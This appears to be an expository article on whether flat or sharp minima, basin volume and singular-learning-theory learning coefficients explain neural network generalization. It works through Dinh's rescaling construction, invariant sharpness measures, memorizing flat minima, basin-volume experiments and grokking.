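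The ordinary Bayesian information criterion can still be the right tool for finding the smallest of the best-fitting models, which need not be the one with the highest evidence. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that, for factor analysis and under explicit assumptions, the criterion finds this smallest model as data accumulate.

For neural networks, sBIC would require each architecture's learning coefficient for every simpler network that might have generated the data. Researchers have derived these coefficients for reduced-rank regression (a linear network with one hidden layer) and some mixture models, but not for the image classifiers and language models that practitioners want to compare.

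## Flatness, basin volume and claims about generalization

The curvature term in the Laplace evidence also underlies a popular explanation of why networks generalize. According to this explanation, training finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the training loss, and networks at such minima predict well on new data. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, trace the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1994. Researchers usually measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

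### The argument from volume

One argument for flat minima is based on description length. At a flat minimum, one can store the weights with fewer digits without raising the loss, so the model has a short description, and simple models tend to generalize. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also required the minimum to be about equally flat for every weight.

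The Bayesian version uses the Laplace evidence, which contains the factor det(H)^(−1/2), so a smaller determinant means a larger basin and higher evidence. If the curvature is a quarter as large in each of 1,000 directions, the basin is twice as wide in each direction and its volume is 2^1000 times larger, which adds 693 nats to the log evidence. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) call the idea that training tends to end in large basins the volume hypothesis. They treat it separately from the claim that flat minima generalize, because a basin can be easy to find and still predict badly.

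### Making a minimum sharp without changing the function

Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that ReLU rescaling can make any minimum with a nonzero Hessian arbitrarily sharp. For the one-unit network a·ReLU(bx) with positive inputs of mean square 1 and a true slope of 1, the mean loss is ½(ab − 1)². At every point with ab = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0.

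| Weights a and b | Trace of the Hessian | Highest loss within distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 2 and 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.022 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.50 |

All three rows compute the same function, so they have the same test error. A different minimum with worse test error and a trace of 3 would look sharper than the first row and flatter than the second.

The last column uses another common definition of sharpness, the largest increase in loss within a small ball. In the third row, the ball reaches b = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input. Dinh and colleagues apply the same step more generally, shrinking one layer's weights until the ball contains the point where they are all zero.

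Rescaling also affects flatness measures that cover many directions at once. In a network with 78,400 weights in the first layer and 1,000 in the second, shrinking the first layer and enlarging the second can push all but at most 1,000 of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues above any chosen value. The researchers found no similar way to manipulate one measure, the largest increase in loss within a random low-dimensional subspace.

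Defining flatness as the volume of the connected low-loss region fails in a different way, because this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero. In the one-unit network, the region is a strip around the curve ab = 1. Like the arms of the cross-shaped posterior, the strip has the same area in every tenfold range of a, so its total area is infinite. Weighting the volume by a Gaussian prior makes it finite, but it then depends on the prior as well as the loss.

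### The flattest and the balanced point

One reply is that weight decay favours the balanced point on the orbit, so training does not end at an arbitrary one. In the one-unit network, the balanced point is also the flattest, because a² + b² is both the squared norm and the trace.

For a ReLU unit with incoming weights v, outgoing weight a and d independent standard normal inputs, the balanced point ‖v‖ = |a| minimizes the Hessian trace only when d = 1. At a perfect fit under half the squared error, the trace is the average squared norm of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. The derivative with respect to a contributes ½‖v‖², and the derivatives with respect to v contribute ½da². For a fixed product ‖v‖|a|, the sum is smallest when ‖v‖ = √d·|a|. With 100 inputs, the incoming norm at the minimum is therefore ten times the outgoing one, and the trace at the balanced point is about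 five times the minimum.

The minimum is √d·‖v‖|a|. Its sum over all units is √d times the sum of norm products that weight decay penalizes. Once each solution is rescaled to its best point, the flattest solutions for such networks without biases are therefore also the ones with the smallest norm, so any benefit of flatness could equally be a benefit of small norm.

Training also doesn't always reach the point that weight decay selects, as the OptuNet experiment showed. In normalized networks, the weight length depends on the learning rate, and doubling the length divides the curvature by four for the same function. In an experiment that varies the learning rate, flatness can therefore change with the learning rate regardless of what the network has learned. Selection by training makes flatness comparisons more reliable only between networks trained with the same procedure.

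### Invariant measures and the metric

Another reply is to define sharpness so that rescaling cannot change it. One such measure, used by Vardhan and colleagues, is the smallest Hessian trace on the orbit. Another is curvature relative to the size of each weight, such as Σᵢ wᵢ²∂²L/∂wᵢ². For a single unit with slope β, the first gives 2β and the second 2β², wherever the weights lie on the orbit.

The rescaling construction does not change either measure, but other changes that preserve the function can affect them differently. A slope of 2 from one unit gives a smallest trace of 4 and a relative sharpness of 8. If two identical units contribute a slope of 1 each, the smallest trace is still 4, but the relative sharpness falls to 4. With M identical units, the relative sharpness is 8/M, so adding redundant units makes the same function look arbitrarily flat by that measure.

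In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi and colleagues address changes of coordinates, which Dinh and colleagues treat in a separate part of their paper. If the loss is ½w² and we use the coordinate u = w/10 instead of w, the loss becomes 50u² and its second derivative rises from 1 to 100. A step of 1 in u is a step of 10 in w, so the metric, which converts coordinate steps into squared distances, also rises from 1 to 100. Dividing the Hessian by the metric therefore gives 1 in both coordinate systems. With many weights and a metric M, the determinant, trace and eigenvalues of M⁻¹∇²L at a minimum are the same in all coordinates.

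This does not address the rescaling construction. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) changes the point within the same coordinate system, so M is the identity matrix at both points and the trace still rises from 2 to 100.01. Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave symmetries to future work.

A metric that varies over weight space can fix this. A diagonal M with entries 1/wᵢ², for example, gives the relative sharpness above. The Fisher information matrix is a common alternative, but it is singular in an overparameterized network. Even where it is invertible, it equals the Hessian at a perfect fit under half the squared error, so every eigenvalue of M⁻¹∇²L is 1 and the measure cannot distinguish between minima. Consistency alone therefore does not determine the metric, and the choice affects the results. Kristiadi and colleagues, using the metric implied by the Adam optimizer, found that Adam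 reaches much sharper minima than stochastic gradient descent.

### Whether the flattest minima generalize

Comparisons of trained networks have given mixed results on whether sharpness correlates with generalization. According to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), a large 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues found that sharpness correlated with generalization better than other kinds of measure did. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes a new measure, cites work from 2023 that found no strong correlation across a range of modern architectures.

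Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, attribute the weak correlation between sharpness and generalization mainly to sharp networks that generalize well, whose existence Dinh's construction predicts. They therefore ask only whether all of the flattest minima generalize. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

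For two-layer ReLU networks without biases, they prove that every flattest minimum generalizes when the number of training examples is somewhat larger than d. With biases, some flattest minima memorize the training set. These minima have one hidden unit per training example, each active only on its own example, so the network outputs zero for every input outside the training set. A bias lets a unit respond to a single corner of the cube of inputs. Without one, the unit's boundary passes through the centre of the cube, so the unit is active on about half of all inputs.

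The proof that memorization is as flat as possible takes one inequality. Let x′ be the input with an extra 1 for the bias, aᵢ the outgoing weights of the active units and zᵢ their activations. The squared gradient of the output is

‖x′‖² Σaᵢ² + Σzᵢ² ≥ 2‖x′‖ |Σaᵢzᵢ| = 2‖x′‖|y|.

The right-hand side depends only on the training example. Both a memorizing network and a four-unit network that computes the correct rule everywhere can reach it on all examples at once, so the trace of the Hessian cannot be used to distinguish the best solution from the worst.

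The researchers then used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) to train networks with d = 30 on 100 examples. SAM computes each gradient at weights shifted slightly towards higher loss, which steers training towards flatter regions.

| Two-layer network | Do all flattest minima generalize? | Did SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalization | yes | yes |
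| Simplified layer normalization | no | yes |

In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but the flatter minimum generalized much worse. With layer normalization, SAM generalized almost perfectly even though equally flat memorizing solutions exist, so flatness cannot explain its success there.

Vardhan and colleagues prove a positive result for two-layer networks without biases, assuming standard normal inputs, as many examples as input dimensions, and labels that depend on only a few input directions. For ReLU networks whose incoming weights are badly misaligned with those directions, the trace is at least about √n times the minimum, even after the best rescaling. If label noise is low and the network can represent the target function well, every solution within a constant factor of the flattest generalizes.

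They add that the result extends to networks with biases, because the memorizing construction relies on discrete inputs. A direct calculation contradicts this. It uses 10,000 examples with 10,000 standard normal inputs each, and the true function is the ReLU of one input direction. Each example has length about 100, but the component of any other example along it is typically about 1. A network can therefore memorize the training set with one hidden unit for each example that has a nonzero label. The unit points along its example, and its bias makes it active only when an input's component in that direction exceeds 50. This network fits the training set and outputs zero on practically every new input. At its flattest rescaling, its trace is 2‖x′‖ times the average label size of 0.4, or about 80, compared with about 100 for the correct one-unit network.

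The norms rank the two networks in the opposite order. The sum of norm products, excluding biases, is 1 for the correct network and about 80 for the memorizing one. In networks without biases, flatness and small norm favour the same solutions. Here they favour different solutions, and the one with small norm generalizes. This fits the better performance of weight decay in Wen and colleagues' experiment with biases.

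### Basin volume and the amount of data

Fan and colleagues measured basin volumes in larger networks. They started from a trained network and moved along each of 500 random directions, scaled by the sizes of the weights, until the training loss exceeded a threshold, usually 0.1. The volume is proportional to the average of r^N, where r is the distance travelled in each direction and N is the number of weights.

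They first trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with extra, wrongly labelled images, and measured the size of their basins using only the loss on the correctly labelled images. These networks fitted the correctly labelled images but generalized worse, and their basins were almost always smaller. Adding about 3% of wrong labels was often enough to make a visible difference. This supports the volume hypothesis, since the smaller basins can explain why ordinary training rarely finds such solutions.

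The relation between basin volume and test accuracy reversed when the amount of correctly labelled data varied. Networks trained on a small part of a dataset had much larger basins than networks trained on more of it, but much worse test accuracy. Every basin was measured with the loss on the small part. Better solutions therefore existed for the small dataset, but their basins were too small for training to find. More data shrinks nearly all basins, but those of the worse solutions shrink faster.

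Minima with larger basins thus generalized better than those found by training with wrong labels, but worse than those found by training with more data. Sharpness can also reflect the function a network has to learn. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams (2025) found that tighter decision boundaries can increase sharpness even in networks that classify perfectly.

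The volume estimates are crude. With 100,000 weights, a direction in which the basin extends 1% farther counts e^995 times as much, so the average depends almost entirely on the longest of the 500 distances. The method also measures only the part of the basin that straight lines from the trained weights can reach. Fan and colleagues therefore interpret only large differences between networks with the same architecture. They also checked the distances directly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that they were longer for networks trained on less data. On two other tasks, modular arithmetic and classifying points on a spiral, networks trained on more data sometimes had the larger basins.

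### Degeneracy instead of curvature

Singular learning theory offers a rival explanation. In the post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland argues that low-loss regions are better described as valleys than as basins. Directions that leave the loss exactly constant reduce the number of weights that affect the function, and the places where valleys cross or change shape matter most. On this view, the learning coefficient ℓ measures effective complexity, and adding a small constant to the Hessian to make it invertible hides the relevant information.

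A reply to the post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives the example of the losses w⁴ and w⁶, which both have zero curvature at their minimum, so the Hessian there cannot distinguish them. But the loss stays below one millionth over a width of 0.063 for w⁴ and 0.2 for w⁶, and the coefficient ℓ is ¼ for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶. The coefficient also avoids the problem raised by Dinh's construction, because rescaling multiplies the volume near a minimum by a constant and does not change the exponent that defines ℓ.

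Estimates of ℓ do not fully share this invariance, because the localizing Gaussian depends on the Euclidean distance between weights. With 50,000 examples and γ = 100, a direction with curvature 0.001 adds 0.02 to the estimate. If rescaling shrinks the corresponding weights tenfold, the curvature rises to 0.1 and the contribution rises to 0.41.

Curvature also still matters at realistic dataset sizes. If two minima have the same ℓ but one has ten times the curvature in 1,000 directions, its log posterior mass is 1,151 nats lower. At 50,000 examples, a difference of 1 in ℓ changes log posterior mass by only log n, or 10.8 nats, so ℓ would have to differ by about 106 to have the same effect. This supports Hoogland's concession that small eigenvalues should be a useful proxy for how well particular models generalize, though a less informative one than exact zeros.

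The theory's prediction about test error is also narrower than the claim that degenerate solutions generalize. The expected error of Bayesian prediction is about ℓ/n, so with 50,000 examples, a difference of 100 in ℓ changes the error by only 0.002 nats per example. This formula describes solutions that minimize the expected loss on new data. A memorizing solution has high expected loss, which accounts for most of its test error.

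Hoogland's biggest source of doubt is the gap between Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent. According to *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026), the link between the local coefficient and generalization has so far been empirical, with no theoretical guarantee.

### Learning coefficients during grokking

Grokking is a useful test because the same network first memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies it in two-layer networks that learn addition modulo a prime, using an activation function that squares its input. The main experiment uses the prime 53, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random starts.

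The coefficient, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed and training accuracy hardly changed. The trace of the Hessian followed nearly the same course until the end of the transition. After both accuracies levelled off, the coefficient fell further to a plateau, but the trace began to rise.

The experiment shows that the estimate tracks the onset of generalization, but not that it does so better than curvature, because the two measures diverged only after accuracy had stopped changing. The researchers suggest that weight decay was then simplifying the network while increasing the loss curvature along the directions that still affected its outputs.

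The paper's formulas give less support to the idea that training moves to a less complex solution. For a prime p and K hidden units, the paper derives a coefficient of at most ½pK for memorization and a typical value of ½K(3p − 1) for the generalizing solution. In the main experiment these are 27,136 and 80,896, which would make the generalizing solution more complex. Its coefficient falls below 27,136 only if the final network effectively uses fewer than about 344 distinct units. The two formulas also describe different models, because the memorization formula holds the hidden weights fixed. The paper presents its value for the generalizing solution as a reference that trained networks may fall below.

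Fan and colleagues also studied grokking in modular arithmetic and found that basin volume shrank steadily as the network moved from memorization to generalization. This can be consistent with a falling learning coefficient, because volume at a fixed loss threshold depends on a constant as well as on ℓ. A basin can therefore be smaller at a threshold of 0.01 and still have a smaller exponent. The shrinking volume is harder to reconcile with the falling Hessian trace in the quadratic networks. The architectures differ, so neither result establishes how flatness changes during grokking in general.

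### Shared symmetries and degeneracy that varies

A symmetry that contributes equally to every solution cannot explain why one generalizes better than another. In a ReLU network with 100 active hidden units, rescaling adds 100 flat dimensions to the data loss at every solution. This lowers every solution's ℓ by 50, so the differences between solutions stay the same. Like Murfet, Hoogland therefore considers such generic symmetries uninteresting. Degeneracy that varies between solutions could explain why some generalize better. Examples from the post are a unit that has no effect on the output because a weight is zero, and nonzero weights whose effects cancel.

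Even when all solutions have the same symmetries, their orbits can have different volumes. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) study this effect for Langevin dynamics. In the long run, the probability of a function is proportional to its likelihood (at a temperature set by the noise) times the integral of the prior over its orbit. They calculate which functions this integral makes more probable as the prior becomes very wide.

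When the slope β is the product ab of two weights, the preference for smaller slopes disappears as λ goes to zero. The integral along the orbit is proportional to K₀(λβ), so its value at β = 1 is 1.95 times its value at β = 10 when λ = 0.01, and 1.2 times when λ = 10⁻⁶.

For a product of two square matrices, the orbits of matrices close to low rank still have more volume, even though the symmetry group is the same for every invertible matrix. Apart from how well each fits the data, a two-by-two matrix with singular values 1 and 0.1 receives about 2.35 times the weight of one with both equal to 1.

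In ReLU networks with biases or at least two hidden layers, a positive fraction of all weight settings switches off every path to the output, so the network outputs zero everywhere. As the prior widens, almost all other settings produce enormous outputs that fit the data badly, so in the limit all the posterior probability is on the zero function. Portilheiro and colleagues call this neural heat death. When they simulated a network with three hidden layers and no weight decay, its loss rose over time as more runs ended at the zero function. With weight decay, the share of runs at the zero function agreed with the equilibrium predicted by the theory.

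Shared symmetries can therefore favour some functions over others, but the favoured functions need not generalize. A preference for low rank helps if the true relationship has low rank, whereas a preference for the zero function prevents learning. The effect also requires noise that moves the weights along their orbits. Gradient noise does not do this to first order, so orbit volumes may have little influence on which function a trained network computes.
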